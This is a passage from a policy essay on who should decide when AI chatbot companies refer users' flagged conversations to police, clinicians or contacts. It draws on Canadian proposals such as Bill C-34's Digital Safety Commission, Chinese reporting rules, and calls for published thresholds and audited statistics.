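Several Canadian proposals would take that choice away from companies. An article in The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, argued that Parliament should take advice from mental health professionals, privacy experts and police, and define when a company must refer a flagged conversation. But Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, told the radio station 620 CKRM that a legal baseline would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. If she is right, the main benefit of legislation would be to stop companies from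 changing their thresholds whenever they liked.

An earlier article in The Tyee also proposed an independent digital safety commission, much like the body of threat assessors that Diab considered. Such a body would make the first judgement instead of the company or armed police, and it would have no subscription income to protect. It could also learn from cases at many companies, including those of users who had moved from one chatbot to another.

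Diab objected that such a body would still lack context, but his own account of Tumbler Ridge suggests a partial answer. Police had visited the killer's home several times over her mental health, she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once, and officers had taken guns from the house, though their lawful owner later petitioned for their return. Unlike OpenAI, a public body with access to those records could have read the chat logs alongside them.

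With that access, the body might look up the psychiatric and police records of several people the software had flagged by mistake for every dangerous user, and it would then hold a government file on each of those people. This might be acceptable for a credible threat to kill. It is much harder to defend when a user has only said that his flat is bugged, particularly in a country where the state sometimes bugs flats.

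Clinicians working under contract are another possibility. OpenAI already has mental health experts to help with difficult police referrals. A clinician who talked to the user, with the user's consent, would learn far more than one who only read a transcript. But a clinician who depends on a company for work may hesitate to tell it that its product is making someone ill. Clinicians who talk to users may also take on a therapist's legal duties towards them, including the duty to protect, so companies might be reluctant to allow these conversations.

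Dividing these decisions among the groups seems better than giving them all to one. Company staff can handle the first three steps, where mistakes do little harm and speed is useful. A clinician should approve a notice to a contact. An independent regulator could set the minimum evidence for each step and later check a sample of decisions, including decisions to do nothing, without seeing users' names. Emergencies should go straight to emergency services, because a commission that meets on weekday mornings can't respond in time when a man is leaving home with a knife.

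Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission that could do some of this. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that the bill would put in place crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety group in Canada, told The Canadian Press that the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details. One such detail is whether the commission would supervise companies' procedures or judge individual cases, since only the second would require it to read people's conversations.

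### What companies should publish

Outsiders had trouble learning even the basic rules after Tumbler Ridge. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes a complaint that finding out companies' safety policies shouldn't take a meeting between a minister and executives. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wants companies to publish risk plans that others can review, rather than rely on internal policies that come to light "only after tragedy". O'Leary promised that OpenAI would work with Canada on transparency about police referrals and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems, but she did not promise to publish the results.

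China requires more reporting, though to the state. The Measures require large providers to send the provincial regulator a safety assessment that covers how they identify users in extreme situations and intervene, but don't require them to publish it. Providers must also offer the public a channel for complaints and reports, and tell people the outcome. If that rule covers a mother's report about her son, she might learn more from a Chinese company than from one with a strict policy of listening without answering.

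A company that notifies anyone about a user's delusions should publish which kinds of danger count, how imminent the harm must be, who makes the decision and how a user can appeal. It should announce any change to these rules and the date it takes effect. A violent user could learn from the published criteria not to mention when he plans to act, and an abusive husband could write a report to fit them. The company can reduce these risks by keeping the software's exact triggers private.

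Each year the company should publish how many users its software flagged, how many flags reviewers rejected and how many people it notified. Nobody can judge whether the threshold is sensible from the number of notices alone, so the company should also follow up a sample of users, with their agreement, and report how many were ill, how many got help and how many were harmed by the person it told. An outside auditor should check the sample, which should include some users the company decided not to tell anyone about.
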